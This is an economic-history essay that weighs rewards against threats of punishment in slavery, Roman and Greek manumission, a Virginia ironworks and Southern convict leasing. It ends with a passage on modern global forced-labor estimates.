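The surviving quotas do not match Baptist's description. In 1823 the Alabama planter James Tait expected his slaves to pick an average of 25 percent more Mexican cotton than ordinary green-seed cotton. The same people were picking both in the same year, so the difference came from the plant. He lowered the quotas in 1824 because rain had damaged the crop. On the Hillyer plantation, pickers reached their quotas in only 6 percent of the daily records for 1818, so an owner who whipped for every shortfall would have whipped nearly every picker on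 most days.

Olmstead and Rhode also tested a rising quota against their actual picking records. Even in the mildest version, where quotas started afresh each season and had an even chance of rising when someone beat them by more than 20 pounds, pickers would have fallen short on three days out of four. They had already accused Baptist and two other historians of mishandling evidence in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018). Their case against Baptist on the growth of picking is strong, but it leaves open how much less slaves would have picked in any given year without the threat of a whipping.

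Enslaved people also picked more cotton on larger plantations. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that doubling the number of pickers was associated with about 9 to 13 percent more cotton per person each day. Gang discipline can't explain this directly, because people picked individually. Larger plantations may have had better land or more cotton ready to pick, or their owners may have kept closer track of how much each person picked.

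Rice growing was heavier work, but it depended less on constant driving. Planters in coastal South Carolina and Georgia commonly assigned each slave a task, such as hoeing a quarter of an acre, and let him use the rest of the day for himself. An overseer could inspect the quarter-acre when the slave had finished, and free time was an inexpensive reward. The slave still faced a whipping if he left the task undone. Hoeing wet ground is about as effort-intensive as farming gets, so effort alone would suggest a gang with a driver, but how the planter could check the work also affected the mixture of pain and reward.

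Cotton picking is the best example in this group of work that took some care, was easy to check, and was done under threat of the whip. It counts against any strong claim that pain cannot produce careful work. The galleys with separate oars support such a claim, but they are a less direct test because they required skill. A bad day of picking, unlike a bad day of pruning, did little damage, and the overseer could usually find it that evening. Leaves in the basket lowered the value of the cotton, but the owner could still plant again in the spring.

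## Skilled, domestic and managerial slaves

Slaves also did work in which a mistake could do far more harm than careless cotton picking. In Rome they ran farms and shops, kept accounts, treated the sick and taught their owners' children. Cicero's secretary, Tiro, took down his letters and speeches, and was a slave until Cicero freed him in 53 BC. Another of Cicero's slaves, Dionysius, looked after his valuable library, but stole many of the books and fled across the Adriatic.

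Tiro's career is enough to refute the claim, which Cairnes came close to making, that slaves will not do careful work. The care-intensity thesis is about how owners got such work, so testing it requires comparing what skilled slaves stood to gain or suffer with what slaves who dug and carried could expect.

### Property and freedom as incentives

A Roman slave's peculium, the property he managed but his owner legally held, could be anything from a few coins to a workshop, and it could include other slaves. Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor Tiberius who handled treasury money in Gaul, had sixteen slaves of his own with him when he died in Rome, among them a doctor and two cooks.

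Suppose a slave shopkeeper is worth 2,000 sesterces, and his owner lets him keep 200 of the profit he makes each year. After ten years the shopkeeper can offer 2,000 for his freedom. By then the owner has had the rest of the profit, and he can use the payment to buy a younger man. The owner could legally have taken the 200 every year, but then the shopkeeper would have had little reason to earn it.

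Owners also had a legal reason to grant a peculium. If the slave's business failed, his creditors could usually claim from the owner only the value of the peculium and whatever the owner had gained from the deal. A peculium was therefore useful to the owner even if the slave would have worked just as well without one.

Varro, who wrote on farming in the first century BC, recommended rewards for slave foremen in particular. He wanted them to have a peculium and to have children with women on the estate, to make them steadier and more attached to the place. A family was a real reward, but the owner could also hurt or sell its members.

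A slave could build up a peculium without working well. Seneca remarked that slaves saved for their freedom by going hungry, and a slave who handled his owner's money could save faster by stealing some of it.

American slaves sometimes had similar arrangements, usually with much less hope of freedom. Frederick Douglass worked in Baltimore as a caulker, sealing the seams of ships, which leak if the caulker is careless. In his *Narrative* (1845), he recalls handing over his wages every week to Hugh Auld, who sometimes gave him back six cents out of six dollars to encourage him. The six cents had the opposite effect, because Douglass took them as an admission that all the money was rightfully his.

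In 1838 Auld agreed to let Douglass find his own jobs and keep whatever he earned above $3 a week, as long as he paid for his own food, clothes and tools. Douglass worked nights as well as days and began to save. Auld ended the arrangement that summer after Douglass was late with a payment, and Douglass escaped to New York within weeks. The larger reward clearly made him work harder, but it did not produce the good will that Fenoaltea expected rewards to bring.

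Freedom was the largest reward most owners could offer. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, argued that manumission was common enough in Rome to give slaves a reason to cooperate and behave much like free workers, whereas American slaves had little hope of being freed. But a promise of freedom motivated slaves only if they trusted their owners to keep it.

Greek owners may have found a way around this problem. Many slaves freed in Greece had to keep serving their former owner for some years, or until the owner died, an obligation called *paramone*. About a thousand inscriptions from Delphi record manumissions. Gauthier (2025), in *Incentives and the Economics of Freedom*, argued that paramone made the owner's promise credible.

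Suppose a slave has saved 500 drachmas and his future work is worth 300. An owner who takes the money and frees him has 500 drachmas, while one who takes the money and breaks his promise also keeps the work, for a total of 800. If the bargain already entitles the owner to most of the slave's remaining work, he has almost nothing to gain by cheating.

In Gauthier's model, keeping a share of their earnings motivates slaves to work, while a high price for freedom selects the ablest, since others can't raise the money. This would explain why Greek slaves paid well above the recorded sale prices to free themselves. His simulations reproduce the high prices and the large share of conditional manumissions. However, owners could also charge more because slaves had nobody else to buy freedom from.

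Paramone also made freedom less of a reward. Many of the Delphi contracts allowed the former owner to punish a freed person who did not serve properly, so a slave could pay for freedom and still work under a threat of pain. Historians disagree about the legal status of these people. *Manumission with Paramone* argues that Greek cities recognized only slaves and free people, and rejects the common view that people under paramone were half free.

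### Which slaves did owners free?

If owners used freedom to motivate slaves whose work was hard to judge, those slaves should have gained freedom more often than others. Dari-Mattiacci looked for this pattern in records from Rome, Suriname and Louisiana. The records support the prediction, but each set has serious limits.

The Roman evidence comes from Sandra Joshel's study of 1,470 people in the city of Rome whose inscriptions, mostly epitaphs, name their occupations. Dari-Mattiacci found that freed slaves were generally more common in the jobs he considered hard to observe. The sample contains hardly any farm hands or miners, and it covers only people who got an inscription.

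That selection alone can create a pattern. Suppose owners free 20 of 100 household servants and 20 of 100 craftsmen. Every freed person gets a gravestone. So do half of the servants who die as slaves, because great households had communal tombs, but only a tenth of the craftsmen who do. There will then be gravestones for 20 freed and 40 enslaved servants, and for 20 freed and 8 enslaved craftsmen. A historian counting them would find that 33 percent of the servants and 71 percent of the craftsmen had been freed, although the true figure for both was 20 percent.

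In Suriname, a Dutch plantation colony, servants made up 53 percent of freed slaves and laborers only 3 percent. These shares don't measure each group's chance of freedom. But a servant was more likely to be freed than a laborer unless servants outnumbered laborers by about 18 to 1, which is impossible in a plantation colony.

It is less clear that servants owed this advantage to their work. They lived close to their owners, and slaveholders throughout the Americas freed women who had borne their children, along with the children. Owners who freed their own children were acting on kinship rather than rewarding careful work.

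The Louisiana records allow a more direct comparison, because they include slaves who stayed enslaved. Owners freed 1.3 percent of the slaves in hard-to-observe jobs and 0.2 percent of the others. That is more than a sixfold difference, but it rests on only 71 freed people, so a few owners who freed several slaves at once could have changed it considerably. The chance of being freed was also tiny in both groups. If the figures are anywhere near what slaves expected, freedom can't have been the main reason most of them did good work.

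Skilled slaves were also better able to pay for their freedom. A carpenter could make a chest in the evenings and sell it, while a cane cutter had little to sell except perhaps vegetables. So more carpenters than cane cutters would buy their freedom, even if owners were equally willing to sell it to both. The records are also of little help in choosing between the two theories, because the jobs that were hard to observe often needed care too.

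### An ironworks in Virginia

In *Disciplining Slave Ironworkers in the Antebellum South* (1974), the historian Charles Dew used William Weaver's ledgers and letters to reconstruct how Weaver managed slaves with both rewards and threats. Weaver owned a blast furnace, which smelted ore into pig iron, and a forge, which refined the pig iron and hammered it into bars for blacksmiths. In 1860 he owned 31 adult men, and he hired up to a hundred more slaves from other owners each year.

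Weaver paid each worker for anything he did beyond his customary task. A woodchopper had to cut a cord and a half a day, six days a week. He got 40 cents for each extra cord, the same rate as a white chopper. He could spend this "overwork" money at the company store, draw it in cash or buy time off. In 1858 three hired men used some of their overwork money to go home for ten days or two weeks, paying 50 cents for each day off.

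Skilled forge workers earned more, from $3 to $5 for each extra ton. Henry Towles, who heated the iron, made $31.80 from overwork in 1852 and $93.53 in 1856. The 1856 sum was more than 60 percent of the cost of hiring a good hand for a year at the time. Sam Williams, who hammered out finished bars, had a savings account at a bank in Lexington. His work helped give Weaver's brand its good reputation among blacksmiths and merchants.

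Weaver paid forge workers by the ton, which should have encouraged them to rush (the multitask problem). Perhaps it did not, because a smith would soon discover a brittle bar and could tell from the brand where it came from. The forge had only a handful of skilled men, so Weaver could probably have worked out who was responsible.

The skilled men also often went unpunished when they neglected their work. The forge's daily journal often describes Tooler, another forge worker, as "loafing", but mentions no punishment, and he kept his overwork pay. Dew concluded that the managers tolerated some neglect to avoid trouble with workers they depended on. Fenoaltea would expect this, since a resentful forge worker could do expensive damage. The evidence is thin, however, because managers had to write down what they owed a slave for extra iron but had no similar reason to record every blow.

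The woodchoppers are harder for either theory to explain. Chopping is heavy work that needs little care, and anyone can measure a stack of wood, so both Fenoaltea and Dari-Mattiacci would predict threats. But Weaver offered choppers the same kind of reward as his best craftsmen.

The hiring market probably explains this. Weaver paid $45 to $50 a year to hire a slave in the 1820s and $135 to $150 by the mid-1850s, when he often couldn't get as many as he wanted. Owners commonly asked their slaves where they were willing to go, partly because an unhappy slave might run away. In 1857 a hiring agent complained to Weaver after hearing that a manager had sent a woodchopper named Robert into the ore mine, and Weaver demanded an explanation from his managers. A flogging could therefore leave him short of workers the next year, which made punishment less attractive relative to the alternatives, however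 easy the work was to check.

Slaves still did the basic task under threat of pain. Dew found at least two whippings of hired slaves, and in the late 1850s Weaver sold several of his own slaves to Louisiana for their conduct. In 1854 a slave named Anthony refused to travel to the forge on a Sunday, which he called his own day. The manager grabbed him by the collar, Anthony hit back, and the manager struck him on the head with a rock.

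Rewards then encouraged slaves to work beyond the quota. At nearby Glenwood Furnace, a chopper named Daniel Henry cut 248½ extra cords in two years. If he worked 300 days a year, his quota for the two years was 900 cords, and he exceeded it by about 28 percent. Most choppers met the quota fairly easily. Managers could perhaps have raised it, but Dew thought that trying to do so risked causing trouble rather than increasing output.

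James Davis, an ironmaster and Weaver's nephew, drew the opposite lesson about rewards. He had hired a group of slaves for a neighboring forge and reported that all of them had been whipped except Elick, who had received special favors. When Davis tried to hire the group again for 1856, Elick persuaded the others to refuse. Davis concluded that masters should whip slaves occasionally and grant few favors. But a railroad man had offered Elick five dollars in cash to work for him instead, which explains Elick's refusal at least as well as ingratitude does.

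Other historians, including Kenneth Stampp, considered hired industrial slaves among the worst treated in the South. Dew did not deny the violence, but he thought daily life at Weaver's works depended more on bargaining. Both views could be right about different places, since a coal mine operator or railroad contractor who cared less about next year's hiring would have had less reason to bargain.

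When the Union army freed the slaves at the forge in May 1865, 43 of them signed contracts to stay on, and about half were still there in 1866, including nearly all the skilled ironworkers. Williams, Towles and Tooler now received $4 a ton for everything they made and paid for their own food. Because the same men were doing the same work without the threat of whipping or sale, comparing the amount and quality of their iron before and after emancipation would come close to the ideal test of the care-intensity thesis, but Dew did not make that comparison.

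### Beaten servants and enslaved stewards

Household work often needs care, yet owners frequently beat their servants. In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), Harriet Jacobs, who grew up in slavery in North Carolina, describes a doctor's cook. If the doctor disliked a dish, he had her whipped or made her eat all of it in front of him. Seneca writes that Vedius Pollio, a rich Roman, ordered a slave thrown to his eels for breaking a crystal cup. The emperor Augustus, a guest, saved the slave.

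Dari-Mattiacci's model can easily explain these punishments. The doctor tasted the dinner as soon as it arrived, and everyone at Pollio's table could see the broken cup. An owner also spends much of the day near his servants, so watching them takes little effort. Some employers of live-in domestic workers have the same advantage today.

But this explanation makes the Suriname figures harder to interpret. They support his model only if a servant's work was hard to judge, but the beatings are easiest to explain if it was easy to judge. He could answer that domestic service covers very different tasks. A mistress can inspect a polished floor, but she may never learn how patiently a nurse treats her child. Testing the model would then require records that separate nurses from housemaids.

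Fenoaltea's theory predicts that fear would make the cook and the waiter worse at their jobs. A waiter who has seen someone nearly die for breaking a cup might well be so nervous that he drops one himself. Jacobs says that the cook never sent up a dinner without fear, but she doesn't say whether the fear made the food worse. The doctor should have worried even more about ill will, since a cook can poison a household.

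A defender of Fenoaltea could reply that many of these punishments were not meant to improve the work. The Roman physician Galen tells of owners who hit slaves in a rage and injured their own hands, and he treats this as a failure of self-control. An angry owner may well beat a servant even when doing so harms his own interests. This explanation is plausible for Pollio, but explaining every beating this way would be too convenient, and the doctor's cook evidently faced a regular threat. Her case counts against any strong claim that pain cannot secure careful work.

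Both theories predict generous rewards for stewards and treasurers, yet the administrators in the Roman inscriptions tended to remain slaves.

Dari-Mattiacci suggests that owners may have kept them in slavery because they could punish a slave much more severely than a free man, and so deter fraud. This fits his model if fraud leaves good evidence, such as money missing from a locked chest. As with stewards who ran away, an owner could punish fraud severely and still reward good management.

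Fenoaltea's explanation is that slaves were legally convenient to use as agents. A steward could also receive large rewards without being freed, as Scurranus did, so counting freed slaves may miss much of what owners gave in return for careful work.

Owners could also delay freedom until the slave's accounts had been checked. The Roman jurists Labeo and Pomponius discussed slaves whose owners had freed them by will on condition that they produce honest accounts and pay over the balance. Such a promise could keep a slave honest for decades.

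At least some Roman owners apparently wanted a free man rather than a slave for the most responsible work. A Roman law of AD 4 restricted the freeing of slaves under thirty but allowed exceptions for good reasons. The jurist Gaius gives as acceptable reasons that the slave had been the owner's childhood attendant, or that the owner wanted him as a general agent.

The threat of torture may have kept many stewards honest, an important part of the job. But it could not help a steward judge when to sell the wine, and an owner who punished every bad sale would have taught him to avoid risks. The Roman evidence is therefore compatible with pain protecting the owner's money while rewards encouraged good judgment.

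### Why owners used slaves in these jobs

Employers may have used slaves as cooks or ironworkers for reasons other than the incentives that suited the work. Hanes (1996), in *Turnover Cost and the Distribution of Slave Labor in Anglo-America*, observed that slaves in the eighteenth-century British Empire and the American South were concentrated in domestic service and in rural businesses such as farms and ironworks. He argued that these employers had especially high turnover costs. When a free worker quit, they had to search for a replacement and do without labor in the meantime.

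This mattered at Weaver's furnace because, once lit, it ran day and night for four or five months, and workers had to keep feeding it ore, charcoal and limestone. A household without a cook or a farm without hands at harvest has a similar problem. Hanes noted that where employers in these sectors had no slaves, they kept workers in other ways, including indentured servitude and paying workers only after they had stayed for some time.

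Turnover explains why slaves did both heavy farm work and delicate household work, which neither effort nor care alone can explain. It doesn't explain how owners treated the slaves.

Slavery did not completely remove the problem either. In November 1830 Weaver's managers decided to shut down the furnace over Christmas because most of the slaves were going home and the rest did not want to be confined to the works.

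Businesses farther north also paid for reliability. Kennedy, in *The Hidden Economy of Slavery*, studied the accounts of 80 eighteenth-century businesses in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware and found that 67 hired slaves. About 27 percent of the hired slaves did skilled jobs such as forge work, carpentry and barrel making. Kennedy argued that managers found it easier to plan work with slaves than with free part-time workers, many of them from nearby farms. The free workers might leave once they had earned enough or take a day off when they felt like it.

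The rates businesses paid give some idea of how good the work was. An unskilled free man earned about 65 shillings a month. A hired slave cost 45 shillings a month plus food worth four to six pence a day, for a total of between 55 and 60 shillings, or 8 to 15 percent less than the free man's wage. Businesses would hardly have paid so much for slaves who did much worse work. But managers may have accepted somewhat worse work because slaves turned up every day, and these averages don't show whether the gap was wider in skilled jobs.

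In *American Slavery and Labor Market Power* (2020), the economist Suresh Naidu also treats slavery as a remedy for employers' hiring problems. A free worker can quit, and an employer who needs more workers may have to raise wages. Suppose he has ten workers at $10 a month and can attract an eleventh only by offering $11. If he has to pay everyone the same, his monthly wage bill rises from $100 to $121, so the extra worker costs him $21. A slaveholder could buy or hire one more slave without giving the others anything. This advantage is greatest where workers are scarce, in skilled and unskilled work alike.

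In ancient Greece and Rome, the free population's duties and attitudes may have mattered as much as wages to the success of slavery. In *The comparative economics of slavery in the Greco-Roman world* (2008), Scheidel combined several earlier explanations. He argued that slavery's success depended on the kind of work, the incentives available, a society's values and what it required of its free people. Citizens who had to serve in the army for long periods, for instance, could not also be dependable farm workers.

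Prices also affected the result. In an earlier version of the chapter, Scheidel (2005) argued that high wages and cheap slaves led to the growth of slavery in classical Greece and Republican Rome. In later periods of Roman history, wages were lower and slaves more expensive, and slavery may have held steady at a high level or gradually declined. On this account, owners could have bought slave clerks and stewards mainly because free ones were scarce or expensive, and only afterwards worked out how to motivate them.

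In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Socrates advises his old friend Eutherus, who has lost his property in the war and now lives by manual labor, to find work as a rich man's estate manager before he grows too old for physical work. Eutherus answers that he could hardly bear to be a slave. In a city where free men felt this way, a landowner might have had to buy a slave to serve as steward, whether he planned to motivate him with a share of the harvest or by whipping him.

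## Convict leasing and chain gangs in the American South

An owner who crippled a slave lost part of his investment. After the Civil War, Southern governments rented prisoners to companies that had no such investment to protect. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, made an exception for the punishment of crime, and almost every former Confederate state used that exception.

In 1908 an Alabama court convicted a Black man named Green Cottenham of vagrancy and sentenced him to thirty days of hard labor. He couldn't pay the fees of the sheriff, the clerk and the witnesses, and working them off extended his sentence to almost a year. According to Carmack's *Convict Labor System*, the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company paid the county $12 a month for him and sent him down a mine near Birmingham.

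### Who paid whom

A company that leased prisoners fed, housed, guarded and worked them, and paid the government for their labor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Convict Labor in 1923* (1925) reports that 26 percent of the country's working convicts were leased in 1885 and 9 percent in 1905. The 1923 survey found none, although Alabama mines still used convicts. The survey left out county prisoners and counted separately prisoners whom the state housed and guarded while a private firm directed their work.

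States did not always make money from leasing prisoners. For much of the period, Arkansas paid companies to take them, according to Brinkley's (1999) review of Matthew Mancini's *One Dies, Get Another*. Railroads in Alabama at first paid nothing, though they saved the state the cost of feeding the men. Alabama began to make a profit in 1875, when its warden sorted prisoners into three classes by strength and skill and charged accordingly. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System* reports that in 1888 TCI won a ten-year right to every able-bodied state prisoner, for $9 to $18.50 a month each. Counties made their own deals for people like Cottenham, who were serving time for minor offenses.

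Convict labor supplied 2 to 7 percent of Alabama's revenue up to 1895, according to the Alabama Department of Archives & History's *Alabama Convict Labor Revenue and Demographics, 1896* (2021). The share peaked at 25 percent in 1918, when the state was also selling coal its prisoners had dug. These records rule out Brinkley's figure of 73 percent for 1898.

### What a death cost the company

The title of Mancini's *One Dies, Get Another* comes from a Southerner's remark in 1883 that employers had looked after slaves because they owned them, but could always replace a convict who died. A prime field hand sold for about $1,600 in 1860, so an injury that took away a tenth of his working capacity cost his owner about $160. A company with a year left on a convict's lease at $18.50 a month would lose about $22 from the same injury, if the rent reflected the value of his labor.

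In Dari-Mattiacci's terms, the relative cost of punishment would fall from 3 for the slaveholder to about 0.4 for the company. At that level, a company has no reason under his model to keep convicts out of careful work, but it still has one under Fenoaltea's theory.

But replacements were not always free. TCI was already entitled to every able-bodied state prisoner, so it couldn't ask for another when one died. A good miner was also worth more than his rent. Brinkley reports that free miners' pay fell from $1.25 to 50 cents a ton where Tennessee mines used convicts. Even at 50 cents, a man who dug four tons a day for 25 days did work that would have cost $50 in free wages. If rates in Alabama were similar, TCI lost money when such a man died, though much less than the price of a slave.

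Alabama coal officials acted as if experienced men were valuable. They often faked reports of bad conduct to lengthen prisoners' sentences and keep them in the mines. But they often sent sick and dying prisoners home, which saved the companies money and probably also lowered the number of deaths they recorded.

Outside authorities usually imposed light penalties. In 1886 a Georgia legislative committee investigated two mining camps run by Senator Joseph E. Brown's company. It advised the company to "be more careful" and the governor to consider removing a cruel whipping boss, according to Who Built America?'s *Joint Penitentiary Committee Report Excerpt*. Courts could sometimes make an injury more expensive. A convict hurt at Alabama's Flat Top mine in 1922 won damages at trial, according to a later opinion by Judge Estes.

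### The Alabama coal mines

By the 1880s, nearly all of Alabama's several thousand leased prisoners worked in coal mines around Birmingham. They drilled and blasted the rock, then sorted and loaded it by hand. Each man moved 8,000 to 12,000 pounds of slate and coal a day, according to Literary Hub's *How the Slavery-Like Conditions of Convict Leasing Flourished*. At one time, prisoners dug more than a quarter of the coal from Birmingham's pits, according to Truthdig's *Locking Down an American Workforce*.

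Each prisoner had a daily coal quota, and contractors paid cash for anything beyond it. They also whipped men to enforce labor discipline and to punish insubordination and escape attempts. The combination resembles William Weaver's treatment of his woodchoppers, except that Weaver had to worry about whether owners would hire out slaves to him the following year.

At Potosí, forced laborers carried the ore while free pick-men cut it. In Alabama, convicts cut coal, as free miners did at other pits. Cutting coal took judgment, since a badly placed charge could shatter the coal or bring down the roof. The convicts evidently learned the trade, because by one estimate half of them stayed on as free miners near Birmingham after their release. They served sentences of several years, which gave them more time to learn than the draftees at Potosí had. This suggests that lack of training, more than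 the threat of pain, kept forced laborers at Potosí from cutting ore.

Coal miners also had to pick out slate, a task that took care and was easy to skip. A car filled with slate weighs at least as much as one filled with coal, so a quota measured only by weight would give a man no reason to remove the slate. In *Alabama a Slave State* (Mailly 1911), a socialist journalist complained that company weighmen docked free miners for "dirty coal" and credited a two-ton car as 2,500 or 2,700 pounds. He was attacking the companies, but his complaint shows that they checked what was in a car as well as its weight. A boss could as easily have whipped a convict for slate as for short weight. Punishment registers that separate the two offenses would be a good test of whether threats could make convicts do this careful work.

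Nobody could check the roof props from the surface. A man short of his quota had reason to load another car instead of setting another prop, and if the roof fell, he suffered far more than the company did. Free miners paid by the ton had a similar reason to hurry, so this is another case of the multitask problem, which isn't specific to workers driven by pain.

In 1895 a county health officer, Thomas Parke, reported that 90 of every 1,000 prisoners at the Coalburg mine were dying each year. In 1896 there were 745 county prisoners in Alabama's mines, and 181 had died in the previous two years. Among 1,710 state prisoners, 233 had died. If the number of prisoners in each group had been steady, the annual death rates would be about 12 percent for county prisoners and 7 percent for state prisoners, though the Encyclopedia of Alabama elsewhere gives 4 to 5 percent for state prisoners.

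State prisoners had some protection from inspectors, who reduced workloads and punishments in the 1880s and 1890s. County prisoners had much less protection. They may also have arrived in worse health or worked in more dangerous pits, but the gap between the two groups is consistent with companies taking less care of prisoners when no outsiders were monitoring them.

The inspectors also gave each state prisoner a card with his release date, so that he could object if the company kept him too long. Without the card, skill could count against him, because the company most wanted to keep the best miners. A prisoner who understood this had a reason to hide his ability, much as slaves did when owners set quotas by apparent strength.

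### Railways, brick and turpentine

Convicts first rebuilt and extended the railroads, then worked in mining and other extractive industries. In *Forced Labor and Progress*, Lichtenstein (2017) describes them as concentrated in some of the fastest-growing parts of the Southern economy. The table shows roughly what their main jobs required besides hard physical work.

| Work | Where care mattered | How a boss could check |
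|---|---|---|
| Railways | Laying track level and at the right width | Measure the finished track |
| Coal | Blasting, propping the roof, removing slate | Weigh and inspect each car |
| Brick | Molding and firing | Count the bricks and reject cracked ones |
| Turpentine | Cutting pines without killing them | Count the cuts and inspect the trees |
| Roads | Grading and drainage | Watch the gang and inspect the surface |

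Most of these jobs were both heavy and cheap to check, so the list does little to separate Fenoaltea's theory from Dari-Mattiacci's.

Turpentine farming fits Fenoaltea's theory poorly. Workers cut a fresh streak into each pine every week or so to keep the resin flowing, and cutting too deep could weaken the tree. They were also scattered through the woods. Both facts favor rewards over pain, yet Fenoaltea himself said that turpentine farms were the last place where pain incentives survived after slavery, apart from prison gangs. Many of the workers were peons, whom employers held by force until they paid off a debt.

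In the turpentine camps, workers called out as they finished each tree so that a tallyman could count the trees, and a rider inspected the cuts. Swamps and long distances made it hard to run away. This suggests that an employer could use threats to enforce fairly delicate work if he could easily count it and the workers had little chance of escape.

Prison workshops are stronger evidence that convicts could do work that needed care. Under contracts common across the country, the state held the prisoners and a private firm directed their work making shoes, work shirts, chairs and stoves. A bad seam is easier to find than a bad cut on a vine, so Dari-Mattiacci's model can explain this better than Fenoaltea's. But many contractors also paid prisoners for work beyond the daily task, usually at the same rate they paid the prison for the men's labor. The workshops therefore don't show what threats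 could achieve alone.

### Other reasons for putting convicts in these jobs

Race affected which work convicts were given. Texas sent its Black convicts to sugar plantations and gave white and Latino convicts less harsh and hazardous work. All of them were prisoners of the same state, so how well each job suited coercion can't explain why the work was divided by race. Southern textile mills also hired mostly white workers, which made companies less likely to put Black prisoners beside free workers at the looms.

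Employers also used convicts against unions. TCI admitted that its main reason for using them in Tennessee was to break strikes and weaken the miners' organizations. Even a convict who dug less coal than a free miner was useful for this, because he kept the pit open during a strike. Southern Changes' *Leasing Life* recounts that in 1891 and 1892, miners attacked five convict camps in East Tennessee, burned one and set the prisoners free. The miners wanted the jobs, at better wages, so it is unlikely that TCI leased convicts because free men refused to go underground.

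Free workers' refusal to take the jobs is a more plausible explanation for the use of convicts in remote turpentine and lumber camps, where employers had trouble keeping anyone, than in the skilled trades, where organized workers tried to keep convicts out. In 1886 the Knights of Labor, then the country's largest labor federation, called on states to limit convict employment. Convicts might have done even more craft work if free craftsmen had not objected.

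### Prison labor and free wages

Poyker (2019), in *Economic Consequences of the U.S. Convict Labor System*, estimated that competition from convict labor slowed the growth of free workers' manufacturing wages by half a percentage point a year between 1880 and 1900. Women's wages suffered most. To separate the effect of prison labor from other local conditions, he used the capacities of prisons that states had built before they began selling convict labor.

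Sezer's *Convicts and Comrades* (2024) used the same kind of comparison for the South. She found that a 10 percent increase in the share of convict labor led to 9.5 percent more union assemblies and 16 percent more strikes between 1886 and 1905. Convict labor slowed wage growth in counties without unions but had no statistically significant effect in counties with them. The method would mislead if places with large old prisons would have had more labor unrest anyway, but Sezer found no sign of this in union growth before convict labor began. *Coercion and Monopsony in Modern American Manufacturing* (Helper, Naidu and colleagues, 2025) studies prison labor in present-day Alabama.

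These results show that prison-made goods were good enough to sell, but not that prisoners worked as well as free people. Sezer cites federal estimates that prison labor cost 19 percent as much as free labor. If that is the cost of a day's work, a prisoner who produced a quarter as much as a free worker would still have cost less per unit of output. Prison labor could therefore have saved money even if much of the work was careless.

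### Roads and the end of leasing

In Georgia, contractors' bids rose until convicts cost as much as free workers, which removed most of the reason for leasing them. If the care-intensity thesis explained the end of leasing, companies should have given convicts up because they worked badly, but companies would hardly have bid that much for very poor workers. They may have accepted somewhat worse work because convicts worked longer hours and couldn't quit. Lichtenstein points to a different economic weakness, that a company had to keep paying for its convicts in a slump, when it could have laid off free workers.

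In Alabama, leasing was still making money shortly before it ended.

| Four years ending | Net profit from leasing | Share earned in mines | Share of state revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | $2.2 million | 61% | 9% |
| 1918 | $2.6 million | 78% | 9% |
| 1922 | $3.7 million | 92% | 7% |
| 1926 | $3.3 million | 79% | 3% |

Profits from convict leasing were higher in the last period than in the first, but the state's total revenue had more than quadrupled, so the profits had become much easier to give up. Alabama stopped leasing convicts in 1928, four years after the death of a prisoner whom his keepers had lowered into a vat of boiling water.

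Scandal alone seldom ended convict leasing. Arkansas investigated abuses at its Coal Hill mines in 1888 but went on leasing convicts until 1912, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Coal Hill Convict Lease Investigation*. Resistance by free workers could be harder to ignore. Tennessee ended leasing in 1896, after the miners' attacks, but opened its own mine at Brushy Mountain and put prisoners to work there. *From Coal Creek to Brushy Mountain* (2026), a thesis on this change, focuses on the mostly Black men and youths who dug the coal. Alabama also ran prison mines itself after 1912, and in both states officials changed who profited from convict mining but continued the practice.

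Georgia moved its convicts to the roads in 1908, mainly because white voters wanted better roads and had turned against private leases. On a chain gang, guards shackled prisoners together or put irons on their legs and made them dig, haul and break stone in public view. In the 1923 survey, 3,258 of the 3,698 Georgia state prisoners doing productive labor were on public works. Federal engineers encouraged the practice, and after 1916 counties could count convict labor as their contribution to roads that the federal government helped pay for. The work was heavy and easy to watch, so it was at least as well suited to coercion by threats as mining had been.

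The change also brought more white people into the prisons. Georgia had 322 white convicts in 1908 and 916 two decades later, when they made up 27 percent of the total. Lichtenstein argues that juries had been reluctant to send white defendants into the lease system, and that the sight of white men in chains later weakened support for the gangs. In 1932 Robert Burns, a white businessman who had escaped from a chain gang, published a memoir that became a hit film.

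Unemployment did more than the film to end the gangs. During the Depression, free men wanted the road jobs, and many counties could no longer afford to feed and guard their prisoners. The federal government paid for road building to create jobs, on condition that no convicts did the work.

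## Where forced labor is found today

Governments still put prisoners to work, but private employers and traffickers now impose most forced labor. The fullest count is *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the human rights group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration (IOM). They estimate that 27.6 million people were in forced labor on any given day in 2021, or 3.5 of every thousand people worldwide. No newer edition seems to have appeared, and Walk Free's *Global findings* still gives the 2021 figures.

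| Who imposes the labor | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private employers, outside the sex trade | 17.3 million | 63% |
| Private parties, in the sex trade | 6.3 million | 23% |
| States | 3.9 million | 14% |

### How the researchers made the estimates

To measure forced labor by private employers outside the sex trade, interviewers asked 77,914 people in 68 countries whether they or their closest relatives had worked against their will in the previous five years. Their answers covered 628,598 people, including the relatives. A job counted as forced labor only if it met the ILO's definition.

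The researchers then used the five-year data to estimate how many people were in forced labor on a single day. Adults spent an average of 15.4 months in forced labor, so if 100 adults experienced it during the five years, about 26 would be in it on a typical day. For countries without surveys, the researchers used a statistical model to make estimates. No surveys took place in North America, so they modeled that region like northern, southern and western Europe.

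Too few people reported forced sex work for the surveys to measure it. The researchers estimated it by combining the survey results with case records of trafficking victims whom IOM and its partners had helped. For state-imposed labor, they reviewed comments by the ILO's supervisory bodies and other published reports. The total is therefore rough, and the figures for small groups are even less certain. For example, the estimate of 128,000 fishers is probably much too low because relatives on shore may know little about what happens at sea.

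Sexual exploitation makes up a larger share of detected trafficking cases than of the survey-based estimates. According to Xinhua's *UN agency urges technological adaptability to combat human trafficking* (2026), it accounted for 40 percent of the trafficking victims detected in 2024, and forced labor accounted for 38 percent. In the survey-based estimates, privately imposed forced labor outside the sex trade is almost three times as common as forced sex work. The two sources count somewhat different people, since many forced laborers were never trafficked, but the authorities may also be better at finding victims in the sex trade than on building sites.

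### Which sectors have more than their share

A large sector will have many forced workers even if coercion is rare in it. The table therefore compares each sector's share of adults in private forced labor outside the sex trade with its share of all employment. The employment figure for domestic work comes from a separate 2021 ILO report, which counted 75.6 million domestic workers.

| Sector | Share of forced labor | Share of employment | Ratio |
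|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic work | 8.2% | 2.3% | 3.6 |
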